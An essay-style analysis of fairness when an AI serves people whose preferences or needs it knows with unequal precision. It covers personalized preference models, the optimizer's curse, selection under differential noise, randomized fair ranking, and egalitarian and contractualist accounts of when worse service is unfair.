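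*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) fills gaps in a person's record with pseudo-labels, which are the model's predictions of what the person would like. The model first learns from people's recorded choices and then scores a large shared pool of responses that nobody has rated. A separate calibration step for each user checks how well the scores match that user's choices. The method labels a response as liked or disliked only if confidence is high enough, and then trains a new model on both real choices and pseudo-labels. For new users of Chatbot Arena with 12 recorded choices each, average accuracy was 81.0%, compared with 78.4% for the best competing method.

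The calibration gives some protection against importing majority preferences. It can change how much the scores count, but it can't reverse their order. If the model ranks responses in exactly the wrong order for someone, the calibration finds no useful relationship and the method adds no pseudo-labels. This avoids misrepresenting that person further but doesn't directly help them.

People who agree with the majority about most things are at greater risk. Suppose a user shares the majority's taste on nine topics out of ten and has the opposite taste on the tenth. The scores will match about 90% of this user's choices, so the method may confidently accept the scores on every topic. The pseudo-labels would then be wrong on the tenth topic, and further training would reinforce the mistake. The main results of Xu and colleagues are averages over users, which could rise even if this happened often.

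Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that other people's preferences can supplement a person's own history but are a poor substitute for it. On PRISM, predictions based only on eight similar users were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 65.3% for predictions based on the person's own history. Combining 16 assessments based on the person's history with eight based on similar users raised accuracy to 68.1%, but using 16 of each lowered it to 64.6%, so giving other people's preferences too much weight made predictions worse.

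### From predicted choices to people's interests

All of these tests measure how often a model correctly predicts a choice, so they are closer to testing for equal accuracy than for equal satisfaction. They don't account for how much is at stake in each choice, and they use what people choose as the measure of what is good for them.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fully capture user satisfaction, and they didn't test whether their reward model leads to better responses. Zhang and colleagues did use theirs to train a language model, and the average rating of its responses rose from 2.95 to 3.35 out of 5. But the ratings came from three other language models, not from the users whose preferences the responses were meant to fit.

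Because the users in *PAFO* are simulated, the researchers largely chose the size of the minority and how much users' preferences conflict. The results show convincingly that training on pooled data can fail people with rare preferences, but not how many real users are in that position. Both *PAFO* and Cai and colleagues also assume that a person's preferences stay the same, so a model that predicts someone's old choices well could still serve them poorly if their needs have changed.

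## Who receives scarce goods when needs are known with unequal precision

When a good is scarce, misjudging one person's needs can deprive someone else of it. Suppose an AI hands out places in a home-care scheme. Let θ now be a person's need, meaning how much they would benefit from a place, with mean 0 and variance 1 across the population. An AI that gives everyone's interests equal weight tries to help the people with the greatest needs, but it can only pick those whose needs look greatest, and this produces errors in a predictable direction.

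### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example in which three options are each worth 0. Someone estimates the value of each, with random errors that average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, because the option that comes first has usually been overestimated. Anyone who picks the option that looks best should therefore expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With 100 such options, the highest estimate would average about 2.5.

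The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the best option then needs less luck to rank first. But Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, reported that the curse weakens more slowly than they had first calculated. When the true values are one unit apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option's value by an average of 0.54 units, not 0.22 as first reported.

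Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to shrink the estimates. If the AI's prior is right, its shrunken estimates are right on average even for the people who rank highest. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler use a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which, like the James-Stein estimator, can use the estimates themselves to determine how much to shrink them.

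The curse works differently when the AI knows some people better than others. Suppose three people have the same need, and the AI has one answer from Ben and nine from each of the other two. If it compares their average answers without adjusting for how many each person gave, Ben's will be the highest 43% of the time, and the lowest equally often. He is more likely than either of the others to get the place, only because his score is noisier.

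### Helping everyone above a threshold

Suppose the AI helps anyone whose estimated need exceeds 1.5. The true need of 6.7% of people exceeds that level. Half the population has given nine answers, as Ana has, and half has given one, as Ben has. True needs are distributed the same way in both halves.

| | Raw answers, nine / one | Shrunken estimates, nine / one |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who get help | 7.7% / 14.4% | 5.7% / 1.7% |
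| Average overestimate of their needs | 0.20 / 1.11 | 0 / 0 |
| Their average true need | 1.78 / 1.11 | 1.90 / 1.75 |
| Chance of help for someone whose need is 2 | 0.93 / 0.69 | 0.84 / 0.16 |

When the AI uses raw answers, people whose needs it knows as imprecisely as Ben's get help almost twice as often as people whose needs it knows as precisely as Ana's. It also overestimates the needs of Ben's group by far more. Shrinkage removes the overestimates, but then Ben's group gets help less than a third as often as Ana's and becomes the under-served one.

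This is because the AI now requires stronger evidence from people it knows less well. Someone who gave nine answers qualifies if those answers average more than 1.67, while someone who gave only one qualifies if it is above 3. A person whose true need is 2 will rarely give an answer above 3.

This reversal does not hold in the bottom row, where someone with a need of 2 is better off being well known under both rules. With raw answers, people known like Ben do well as a group largely because the AI helps many who don't need it. About 70% of those it helps have needs below 1.5. Ranking by raw answers is therefore a poor way of being fair to little-known people in serious need, though it serves them much better than shrinkage does at this threshold.

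Dorst and Salow, in *Bayesian Injustice*, find the same pattern in a model of graduate admissions. A department has 200 applicants, half of them from prestigious universities, and admits 10. The two groups are equally qualified, but the department knows the prestigious schools better and can judge their applicants more precisely. It estimates everyone's qualifications rationally and without prejudice, yet the median class has eight students from prestigious schools. Of two equally strong applicants, the one from the prestigious school gets in 73% of the time and the other 26%.

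A defender of shrinkage can say that the AI treats people with the same *estimated* need alike. Ben can object that people with the same *true* need don't have the same chance of help. No cutoff in this example meets both standards. If the AI lowered the cutoff for people whose needs it knows as imprecisely as Ben's, it would pass over better-known people with higher estimated needs.

### When supply is fixed

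The threshold rule serves about 11% of the population when the AI uses raw answers and less than 4% when it uses shrunken estimates, so part of Ben's disadvantage comes from the AI giving out fewer places. The results are less extreme if the supply is fixed at 6.7% of the population.

| Rule | People who get help, nine / one | People with needs above 1.5 who get help, nine / one | Average need of everyone helped |
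|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw answers | 3.9% / 9.5% | 53% / 53% | 1.49 |
| Highest shrunken estimates | 9.5% / 3.9% | 88% / 30% | 1.64 |
| Equal shares of each group | 6.7% / 6.7% | 75% / 43% | 1.61 |

The two groups exactly trade places when the AI starts to shrink its estimates. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues study this reversal in general in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*. In their model, a decision-maker sees a score for each candidate, which is the candidate's true quality plus random noise that is larger for one group than for the other. A "group-oblivious" decision-maker picks the candidates with the highest scores, perhaps because it doesn't know how noisy each group's scores are, or because it is forbidden to consider group membership, as in admission by a standardised test. A "Bayesian-optimal" decision-maker knows how noisy each group's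 scores are and picks the candidates with the highest expected quality.

If two groups are equally good on average and equally varied, and there are places for fewer than half the candidates, the group-oblivious decision-maker selects the noisier group, whose members are known less precisely, at a higher rate, and the Bayesian-optimal one selects it at a lower rate. When there are places for more than half, both patterns reverse. For instance, an AI that used shrunken estimates and could help 93.3% of people would turn away 9.5% of those with nine answers and only 3.9% of those with one, because it would seldom be confident that someone with one answer needed little.

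Emelianov and colleagues trace the idea to the economist Edmund Phelps, who used it in 1972 to explain racial differences in wages. If employers pay workers what they expect them to produce, a worker with a high test score will earn less if the employer considers the test less precise for that worker's group.

They then consider a quota that requires each group's selection rate to be at least γ times the other group's. Setting γ to 0.8 gives the four-fifths rule in US guidelines on hiring, and setting it to 1 requires equal rates. Under the same assumptions, a quota never lowers the average quality of the people whom a group-oblivious decision-maker selects. Equal rates raise it unless there are places for exactly half the candidates, in which case the quota changes nothing. In the home-care scheme, equal rates raise the average need of those selected from 1.49 to 1.61. The decision-maker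 had been giving places to people from the noisier group whose high scores were mostly luck, and the quota corrects this error by taking places away from that group, whose needs the AI knows least well.

For a Bayesian-optimal decision-maker, a quota cannot raise expected quality, because the unrestricted choice was already the best available. But Emelianov and colleagues prove that when the noisier group is a minority and there are places for at most half the candidates, the unrestricted choice is at most twice as good as selecting from both groups at equal rates, however noisy that group's scores are. In our example, their formula gives an upper limit of 15% on the difference, and the actual difference is about 2%.

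Equal rates may be even more attractive if the goal is to reach people whose needs exceed 1.5. The quota reaches about 59% of them, almost exactly as many as ranking by shrunken estimates does, because it reaches fewer well-known people in serious need but more little-known ones, in nearly equal numbers. An AI that cared only about reaching as many of them as possible would rank people by the probability that their need is above 1.5, and would help 7.9% of well-known people and 5.4% of little-known ones. A good allocation therefore favours well-known people by a large margin if benefits rise steadily with need, and by a smaller one if help matters only above a certain level of need.

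These results depend on the two groups having the same distribution of needs. Emelianov and colleagues relaxed that assumption using the grades of 384,977 students who took an Indian university entrance exam in 2009. They treated each grade as the student's true quality and added artificial noise. When they made women's scores much noisier than men's, selecting men and women at equal rates raised the average quality of those selected by up to about 20% compared with ignoring gender. When the noise was similar for both, equal rates lowered the quality of small selections by about 2%, because more men had very high grades. The researchers chose the noise, so the experiment doesn't show how noisy the real exam is. But it suggests that equal rates can do more good than harm if the difference in noise is large compared with the difference in true quality between the groups.

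If the AI also systematically underestimates one group's needs, then at some intermediate levels of supply, requiring equal selection rates across groups worsens a selection that ignores group membership. Developers therefore need to know how the AI already chooses before they can predict whom a quota will help.

### Extreme scores

Both decision-makers know, or act as if they know, how reliable each score is. When the AI can't tell whose answers are reliable, the score is also evidence of their reliability. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, argue that an exceptional result can then be a weaker sign of ability than a merely good one.

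Suppose half the people give careful scores with a noise variance of 1/9, and half give careless ones with a noise variance of 9. The AI doesn't know who is who. If someone scores 1, the best estimate of their need is 0.63, and if they score 2, it rises to 0.80. But if they score 3, it falls to 0.48. Very few careful people score 3, whereas careless people do so fairly often, so a 3 probably came from a careless person and the AI should give it little weight.

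An AI that helps people in order of their scores will therefore fill the scheme with careless reporters. A stricter threshold can even lower the average need of those who qualify. In this example, raising the minimum score from 1 to 3 lowers that average from 0.66 to 0.50. *When More Selection is Worse*, by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, shows that the average skill of those who survive a selection process can rise at first and then fall.

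The best estimates avoid this problem, but they underestimate the needs of careful people whose needs are extreme. If the AI knew that someone with a score of 3 was careful, it would estimate their need at 2.7 and put them near the top of the list. Since it doesn't know, it ranks them below people who scored 1. Evidence about their reliability, such as a second answer that agrees with the first, would help them most.

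### A chance that reflects the uncertainty

Some researchers object to always choosing the person with the higher estimate. Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, give the example of two products with ten reviews each, one averaging 3.9 stars and the other 3.8. The evidence that the first is better is weak, so they think it would be highly unfair to rank it first every time. They propose as an axiom that if A has at least as much merit as B with probability ρ, then A should be treated at least as well as B with probability at least ρ. Merit can mean need, as in disaster relief.

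For a list of many people, they define a rule as φ-fair, for a φ between 0 and 1, if it meets this condition for every person and every position k:

chance of a place in the top k ≥ φ × probability of truly belonging in the top k

At φ = 0 the rule guarantees nothing, and at φ = 1 it is fully fair. *Thompson sampling* is an easy way to reach full fairness. The AI draws a possible need for each person at random from its posterior and ranks people by the needs it drew. Suppose Ana and Ben compete for one place, and the AI estimates her need at 0.9 and his at 0.5. Given its usual uncertainty about each of them, there is a 30% chance that Ben's need is greater. Sampling gives him the place 30% of the time, while ranking by estimates would never give it to him.

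Singh and colleagues use a lottery because nobody knows whose claim is stronger, and the lottery gradually disappears as the AI learns more. Broome's defence of lotteries, by contrast, starts from claims known to be equal.

When the AI knows little, full fairness substantially lowers the average need of the people it helps. Sampling deliberately adds noise, and it adds the most where the AI knows least. In the home-care scheme, sampling would help 6.7% of each group, but the average need of those helped would be 1.36, compared with 1.64 when the AI uses shrunken estimates and 1.61 with equal rates.

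Singh and colleagues allow a compromise through φ, the fraction of their fully fair chance that everyone is guaranteed. Tossing a coin between the estimated ranking and sampling guarantees everyone half of that chance, and here it would give an average need of 1.50. The researchers prove that such mixing is generally not the best way to meet a guarantee, and they provide an efficient algorithm for finding the best way. Mixing can be improved on because it doesn't guarantee a place even to the strongest candidate. A better rule can make that place certain by taking some probability from borderline candidates while still meeting their guarantees.

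They also tested the approach on film recommendations and at a 2020 computer science conference, where half the people using a paper recommendation system received rankings that were fairer to the papers. They report that high levels of fairness made the rankings only slightly worse for users. This is encouraging for recommendations, since someone who misses the best paper can read another good one, but it is weaker evidence about scarce care, where giving a place to the wrong person leaves someone in need without help.

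Sampling gives more places to people as little known as Ben than shrunken estimates do (6.7% compared with 3.9%) but, surprisingly, no more places to those of them in serious need. Among those whose needs exceed 1.5, 27% get help with sampling, compared with 30% with shrunken estimates. Among people with needs that high who are as well known as Ana, sampling lowers the share from 88% to 66%. The extra places go mainly to little-known people with moderate or low needs, because a random draw doesn't separate mistaken low estimates from accurate ones.

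Sampling does help people whom the AI keeps misjudging. Suppose Ben's need is 2, but his one answer was 1, so the AI estimates his need at 0.5. If the AI uses that estimate every month, he will never get a place. If it samples again each month, he has about an 8% chance of a place each time and a 56% chance of at least one in ten months. So randomising is most useful when the AI repeats a decision and a single mistake would otherwise exclude the same person every time.

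Singh and colleagues deliberately make fairness depend only on who has more merit, not on how much more, which has an odd result when needs differ in size. Suppose Ana's need is certainly 1, while Ben's has a 60% chance of being 0.9 and a 40% chance of being 3. Full fairness gives Ana the place 60% of the time, because there is a 60% chance that her need is greater. But Ben's expected need is 1.74, so an AI that weighs their interests equally would give him the place. The rule seems reasonable for ranking products, but it is harder to accept when the less likely possibility is that someone is in desperate need.

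### Sharing the cost of uncertainty between groups

Rastogi and Joachims (2024), in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, focus on people who deserve the good but miss it because the model couldn't identify them. Their standard, Equal-Opportunity Ranking, requires the top of the list, wherever it is cut off, to include the same expected share of each group's eligible candidates. They compare the result to a group-wise fair lottery among eligible candidates.

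In the main example, 12,000 people apply for 500 university places. A model gives 1,000 of the 10,000 majority applicants a 90% chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 1% chance. It has little information about the 2,000 minority applicants and gives each of them a 10% chance. These probabilities are accurate on average for both groups. But if staff review applications in order of probability, they will fill the class from the 1,000 majority applicants rated at 90% and never open a minority application, even though about 200 minority applicants are qualified.

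The next table works out what it would take to fill the class under different rules.

| Order of review | Qualified people admitted, majority / minority | Share of all qualified people, majority / minority | Applications reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By probability | 500 / 0 | 51% / 0% | About 560 |
| In proportion to group size | 489 / 11 | 49% / 5% | About 650 |
| Equal-Opportunity Ranking | 416 / 84 | 42% / 42% | About 1,300 |
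| Random order | 416 / 84 | 42% / 42% | About 5,000 |

Reviewing applications in proportion to group size barely helps, because staff must read ten minority applications to find one qualified person. Equal-Opportunity Ranking gives qualified members of both groups the same chance as a random order would, with about a quarter of the work. It still requires more than twice as many reviews as ranking by probability. In a smaller example, Rastogi and Joachims choose four candidates for a medical trial. The expected number of eligible people is 3.3 when choosing by probability, 3.2 with proportional representation and 3.0 with their own Equal-Opportunity Ranking.

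They also found in experiments that sampling usually doesn't meet their standard, which fits the results for the home-care scheme. Sampling gave both groups the same number of places, but of the people in serious need, it reached 66% of those the AI knew well and only 27% of those it knew less well. Even when each person's chance matches the AI's uncertainty about them, most of the harm from that uncertainty can fall on one group.

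If the home-care scheme followed Equal-Opportunity Ranking and counted everyone whose need exceeds 1.5 as eligible, it would help 3.9% of the people known like Ana and 9.5% of those known like Ben, and would reach 53% of the eligible people in each group. Ranking by raw answers gives the same figures. The match is partly a coincidence, because with this supply the cutoff for raw answers is 1.86, close to the median need among eligible people, so noise pushes about as many of them above the cutoff as below it. Still, the match shows that equalising the burden of uncertainty can mean giving up nearly all the gains from correcting the optimizer's curse. The average need of those helped would be 1.49, and most of the people helped in Ben's group would not be eligible.

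That objection is much less serious in the setting Rastogi and Joachims assume, where a person reviews each candidate to find out whether they are eligible. A high place on the list then gives someone a review, not the good itself, so fairness requires extra reviewing. If an AI hands out the good without checking, fairness instead means that some people go without help while others receive help they didn't need.

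Uncertainty can also count in a person's favor when there will be a review. In *Selection under Uncertainty*, the philosopher Luc Bovens argues that the best shortlist can include people with lower expected qualifications if a closer look will follow. Suppose the AI is about to give a place to someone whose need is certainly 1.5 and has time to check one other person first. It could check someone with nine answers and an estimated need of 1.2, or someone with one answer and an estimated need of 0.9. Checking the first raises the expected need of whoever gets the place by 0.03, while checking the second raises it by 0.08. Checking the second helps more because an estimate based on one answer is more likely to be badly wrong.

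So an AI that can gather more information before it decides has a reason to start with the people it knows least about, even if its only aim is to help those in greatest need. *Affirmative information*, the alternative to quotas in *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021), also depends on being able to gather more data. A quota or a lottery is most useful when the AI has to decide before it can learn more.

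## When worse service under equal weights is unfair and when it is only unfortunate

The AI may give Ben's interests the same weight as Ana's and serve him worse only because it knows less about his. Whether this is unfair to Ben depends mostly on why it knows less. Four versions of his case show that the size of his loss doesn't settle the question.

Suppose the AI makes ten decisions for each person and can ask one question after each decision. Ana answers every question clearly. Ben's record could fall short of hers for any of these reasons:

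- He arrived yesterday. He will answer as clearly as Ana did, but he started later.
- He declined to share information. He gave one answer and refused to give any more.
- Developers left people like him out when they gathered data. The AI often misreads how he talks, so his answers have a noise variance of 9 instead of 1.
- He can't express his interests in a form the AI can read. He may be an infant, speak a rare language or have a severe communication disability, and the AI learns nothing from him.

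| Ben's situation | Average expected loss over ten decisions | Expected loss at the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived yesterday (same as Ana at that stage) | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Declined to share | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Left out of the data | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Can't express his interests | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By the tenth decision, the AI serves the person who declined exactly as badly as the person developers left out. Anyone who thinks only one of them has a complaint must be judging by the cause of the poor service.

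### Four accounts of unfairness

On the *disregard* account, unequal service is unfair only if it comes from bias or from caring less about someone. This fits well with Singer's principle of equal consideration, and it seems to imply that an AI with equal weights is never unfair. But ignorance can itself come from disregard. *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) describes attributionism, the view that people are culpable for their ignorance whenever it results from a lack of moral concern. On the disregard account, fairness can therefore depend on how the developer gathered the data as well as on the AI's weights.

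The philosopher Richard Arneson (1999) describes *luck egalitarianism* as the view that justice should remove, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people suffer through no fault or choice of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* quotes G. A. Cohen as saying that the fundamental distinction for an egalitarian is "between choice and luck". On this view, a disadvantage can be unfair even if nobody behaved badly.

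*Relational egalitarians* care about how people stand toward one another. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that equality aims to end oppression, not to compensate people for bad luck. Two people are equals when each accepts a duty to justify their actions by principles acceptable to the other. An unequal distribution matters if it causes, expresses or results from unequal standing.

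Contractualists follow T. M. Scanlon in asking whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, we test a principle by comparing individuals' objections to it with individuals' objections to the alternatives, and many small objections can't add up to outweigh a large one. People can also object that a principle treats them with disrespect. Darwall, in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, quotes Scanlon's remark that a person could reasonably reject an argument that gave his well-being no weight. Equal weights remove that objection but may leave others. Since Scanlon doesn't think intentions directly determine whether an act is permissible, an unbiased AI could still act on a principle that Ben can reasonably reject.

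### Ben arrived yesterday

A newcomer has little to complain about under any of the four accounts. The AI served Ana just as badly on her first day, and Ben will lose as much over his first ten decisions as she lost over hers. A luck egalitarian who compares them today will see a large inequality, but one who compares their whole histories will see none. Peter Vallentyne, for example, thinks justice requires equal initial prospects. Critics point out that a society could assign babies to castes by a fair lottery and still be unjust, but a newcomer's disadvantage, unlike a caste, is temporary.

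A contractualist would ask what principle would be better for Ben. Giving Ana worse service would not help him, and making him answer nine questions first would leave him without service in the meantime. So he can't reasonably reject a principle that requires the AI to act on the best evidence it has about each person.

This changes when a decision is final. When the home-care scheme used shrunken estimates, people in serious need were much less likely to get a place if the AI knew as little about them as it did about Ben, and they don't get a lost place back when the AI knows them better later. If Ben arrived recently because a war drove him from his country, luck egalitarians have a clear reason to call his loss unfair. Relational egalitarians would have one too if recent arrivals became a class of people whose needs always came last.

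### Ben declined to share information

Most luck egalitarians distinguish *option luck*, which results from a risk someone chose to take, from *brute luck*, which doesn't. If Ben understood the risk, his loss is option luck. Ronald Dworkin thinks people should bear the consequences of how they decide to live. But Fleurbaey thinks justice requires us to help a motorcyclist who chose not to wear a helmet and was badly hurt in an accident. On his view, justice could allow Ben to get poor film suggestions but probably not dangerous medical advice.

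It also matters what Ben knew when he refused. Someone who develops a taste for driving while petrol is cheap has chosen the taste, but she hasn't chosen to pay much more for it if the price unexpectedly soars. Similarly, Ben might have refused to answer questions when the AI only picked his films, and then discovered that an update had put it in charge of his diet.

Scanlon uses the value of having a choice to explain who is responsible for losses like Ben's. In one version of his example, city officials who had to remove hazardous waste warned residents to stay indoors, but a curious resident climbed over the barriers and damaged her lungs. She has to bear the loss if nobody owed her more help in avoiding it. By this standard, the developer should have told Ben what he would lose by refusing and let him change his mind. If it did both, he probably has to bear the loss.

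Ben has a reason to object to the developer secretly working out his interests from his private messages, even if that would cut his loss to 0.1. His reason is similar to the one people have in a variant of the waste example, in which the officials remove the waste in secret. Fewer people would get hurt, but the victims would have had no chance to protect themselves. Contractualists reject this secrecy because everyone has a reason not to want officials to hide information on the assumption that the public can't handle it.

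Under Anderson's theory, people are guaranteed effective access to certain goods, though they are free to make do with less. They also must not be made to demean themselves to get those goods. Jonathan Wolff raises a related worry that people might have to make "shameful revelations" to prove they were unlucky. If Ben can get safe medical advice only by telling a company about his addiction, his silence is not the kind of free choice that would make him responsible for the loss.

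### Developers left people like Ben out

Scanlon's *When Does Equality Matter?* fits this case especially well. In it, he argues that an agent who owes a benefit to everyone in a group may not provide it more fully to some than to others without a special justification. For example, a city responsible for paving its streets should not repave rich neighbourhoods more often than poor ones, even if it owes nobody a particular standard of paving.

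He illustrates the idea with two gaps in life expectancy. In his figures, men live 37.1 years on average in Malawi and 74.2 in the United States. He finds the first number appalling, but doubts that the difference makes it so. The gap between Black men in the ten least healthy US counties (61 years) and white men in the ten healthiest (76.4) is smaller, yet he finds it more objectionable *as a gap*. He supposes that public agencies owe both groups health services and provide them more fully to one.

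A developer that charges Ana and Ben the same subscription is in much the same position as the city, which could hardly excuse a street full of potholes by saying that it had never surveyed the street. Not knowing a person's interests is a good justification for serving a newcomer less well, but it is a poor one here, because the developer's own choices about data are why it doesn't know them.

This requirement doesn't favour levelling down. An agency that supplies electricity to two districts has a stronger reason to add an hour a day in the district that gets fewer hours. Scanlon thinks that in many cases unequal provision is objectionable because the agency has ignored its stronger reasons. Making Ana's service worse would not satisfy any of the developer's reasons to help Ben.

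Contractualism also limits when the developer can cite cost as a justification. Suppose collecting the missing data would raise the price of each of a million subscriptions by a dollar. A utilitarian would compare the total cost of a million dollars with the total benefit to people like Ben. A contractualist would compare one subscriber's dollar with what one person in Ben's position could lose. If Ben relies on the AI for medical advice, that gives him a strong complaint. It may even be too strong, since he would have it even if he were the only person the data would help.

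The developer could also argue that everyone can expect to benefit from an imperfect AI, just as nearly everyone can expect to benefit from cars despite the risk of accidents. But this defence is weaker when the people who will lose can tell in advance that they will. In one example from the literature, an Amish farmer named Jeb lives under a flight path, gains nothing from air travel, and dies when debris falls on him. One reply is that Jeb still benefits from living in a society where people are free to pursue their own goals, even when this puts others at a small risk. Ben could accept that and still ask why the AI keeps serving the same people worse.

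Relational egalitarians will probably object too, because Anderson's list of the forms of oppression includes marginalisation and cultural imperialism. An AI that treats one group's speech as normal and everyone else's as noise comes close to both, even if nobody intended it. Luck egalitarians will also find Ben's disadvantage unfair, as they would if a flood had destroyed his group's records. On the other accounts, a disadvantage caused by the flood would be only unfortunate, at least until the developer had a chance to replace the records.

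The verdict is least certain on the disregard account, because a developer that bought the cheapest data may never have thought about people like Ben at all. If failing to think about people counts as disregard, the verdict is largely the same as on the other accounts. Otherwise, much of the neglect that Ben has good reason to resent is excusable on this account.

### Ben can't make himself understood

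A speaker of a rare language can express his interests well, but not to this AI. His case is mostly a more extreme version of being left out of the data.

Anderson argues that treating people as equals may require giving them unequal resources. People who can't use their legs, for example, may need wheelchairs or adapted vans to get around as easily as others. Likewise, someone with a severe communication disability who communicates through eye movements may need special equipment and a patient interpreter. Anderson also holds that we may exclude people from a discussion only if they have proved unable to communicate or unwilling to discuss things fairly, and that they must have reasonable opportunities to regain their place. If a developer treats whatever the AI can't read as an inability to communicate, people will be excluded because of a fault in the AI.

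Infants are a harder case for both Anderson and Scanlon. Anderson bases equality on the moral powers of competent adults, though she also thinks everyone has obligations to dependents. Suikkanen, in *Contractualism*, notes the objection that Scanlon's theory has implausible implications for human beings with limited cognitive abilities. Scanlon suggests that trustees could consider principles on behalf of animals, and parents could do the same for an infant. Critics find this too indirect, since torturing an animal is wrong because the animal suffers. A bad feeding plan is likewise wrong mainly because it harms the child.

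Luck egalitarians have the simplest answer, which is that worse service is unfair because nobody chooses to be hard to understand. They could say this even if no technology or interpreter could find out what a person wanted. Contractualists would call the loss in that case unfortunate, because no principle would serve the person better. Defenders of the disregard account would also call it unfortunate, because no lack of concern would explain the poor service.

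Sometimes people can't say what they need to because nobody has words for it. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this *hermeneutical injustice* when the words are missing because society's shared concepts developed without the people concerned. Her best-known example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because of a professor's sexual advances. When Wood applied for unemployment benefits, she had no name for what had happened, so she gave "personal reasons" for leaving, and the authorities rejected her claim. The women who took up her cause later settled on the term "sexual harassment".

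An AI trained on the writing of that time would have pulled its estimate of Wood's interests toward those of other people who leave jobs for personal reasons. More answers from her might not have helped much, because an error that comes from a missing concept doesn't average out the way random noise does. Fricker distinguishes Wood's case from that of someone whose illness medicine doesn't yet understand. That person may find it just as hard to explain what is wrong, but Fricker treats this as bad luck if the gap in understanding doesn't come from anyone's exclusion.

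### When ignorance excuses

Ben's treatment can be unfair even if nobody is to blame for it, because blame depends partly on what people knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses what he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John's ignorance may excuse him, but most philosophers think it doesn't if the ignorance is his own fault, for instance because he threw away the manual without reading it. Philosophers call throwing away the manual a *benighting act*, because it left him ignorant that what he later did was wrong.

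*Volitionists* go further and hold that John is to blame for throwing away the manual only if he knew at the time that he shouldn't, or if his ignorance of that came from an earlier act he knew was wrong. So blame always traces back to someone knowingly doing wrong. Volitionists would blame a developer who knew it was necessary to test the AI on people like Ben and cancelled the test to save a week, but not one who never thought of testing it on them.

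This would excuse much carelessness. William FitzPatrick argues that people are culpable if they could reasonably have been expected to find out the truth but failed to because of vices such as arrogance, laziness or a lack of curiosity. Neil Levy objects that we can't reasonably expect people to correct a vice they don't recognise in themselves. This objection seems weaker for a large company than for an individual, since a company can hire people who don't share its blind spots. Researchers have also found that reward models can do worse outside English and can fit some groups' opinions badly, so a major developer can hardly claim that the possibility never occurred to it.

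Unlike John in the original example, the AI knows that it has only one answer from Ben, and it expects a loss of 0.5, though it doesn't know what he wants. Alexander Guerrero argues that people who suspect an act is wrong can be blameworthy for going ahead, because uncertainty about possible harm calls for restraint. So a human adviser who knew as much about the risk as the AI does could not plead ignorance of it. That excuse is more plausible for an overconfident AI, which doesn't know how badly it may be serving Ben. In that case, we should ask whether its developer checked its predictions.

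### Whom Ben can complain to

It is uncertain whether it makes sense to blame an AI, but Ben can still complain to the people who built it and sold it to him. A company that takes his money owes him service, so Scanlon's requirement of equal provision applies. It would not apply to a hobbyist who made a film recommender for a few friends and let strangers use it.

But the developer may not have caused the gap in the data. If clinics turned people like Ben away for decades, there will be few medical records of them whoever builds the AI. Fricker thinks hermeneutical injustice has no individual culprit, because it comes from the structure of a society's shared understanding. The developer is still answerable for selling Ben medical advice based on those records without checking whether it was safe for him. The clinics, and the governments that let them turn people away, are answerable for the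 exclusion.

These complaints call for different remedies. Anderson argues that a remedy should match the injustice, and that private satisfactions can't make up for public oppression. A refund might settle Ben's complaint about a bad product, but it wouldn't give his language a place in the health service.

### Film suggestions and medical advice

When the AI has only one answer from Ben, he stands to lose far more from its medical advice than from its film suggestions. A luck egalitarian could find both losses unfair and treat the larger one as more serious. For a contractualist, the larger loss also gives Ben a stronger objection to weigh against the burden that helping him would place on others.

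Anderson would see a difference in kind between card lessons and medical care. She argues that society has no obligation to provide free card-playing lessons, because being bad at cards doesn't make anyone oppressed or stop them from taking part as a citizen. She counts medical care among the things people need to function as human beings. But for most goods, she requires that people have enough, not equal amounts. If people depended on the AI for medical care, Ben would be entitled to good medical advice, but not necessarily to advice as good as Ana's.

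What counts as enough can change. Anderson notes that people in the United States can stand as equals if they are literate only in English, while other countries might require several languages. If people come to need an AI to book a doctor or apply for a job, being badly understood by one will be more like being illiterate than being bad at cards.

Unequal service can be harmful even when the stakes are low. Scanlon follows Adam Smith in objecting to poverty that leaves people unable to go out in public without shame, because it marks them as inferior. A film recommender that keeps offering one group crude stereotypes of its own culture may be insulting even if each person only has a dull evening as a result. A newcomer who gets bland suggestions also has a dull evening, but isn't insulted.

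## Whether fairness obliges the AI to learn more about the people it knows least

Most of Ben's complaints would disappear if the AI knew him better, and an AI that gives his and Ana's interests equal weight already has a strong reason to question him first. That reason stops applying sooner for people who are hard or expensive to understand. Only a separate requirement of fairness would oblige the AI to learn more about them than efficiency requires, and it would have to let people decline to answer.

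### What another answer is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision can be expected to be if one learns something before making it. In personal service we can calculate it exactly. If the AI's expected error about someone is v, and the noise in that person's answers has variance s², one more answer lowers the expected error by

v² / (v + s²)

With s² = 1, another answer is worth 0.167 for Ben and 0.009 for Ana, so an AI that weighs their interests equally asks Ben first unless Ana has more than 18 times as much at stake. If it can ask eight questions, it should ask Ben all eight, after which it will know both equally well. So when everyone's answers are equally clear and easy to get, an AI that weighs interests equally will close the gap in its knowledge without any principle of equality.

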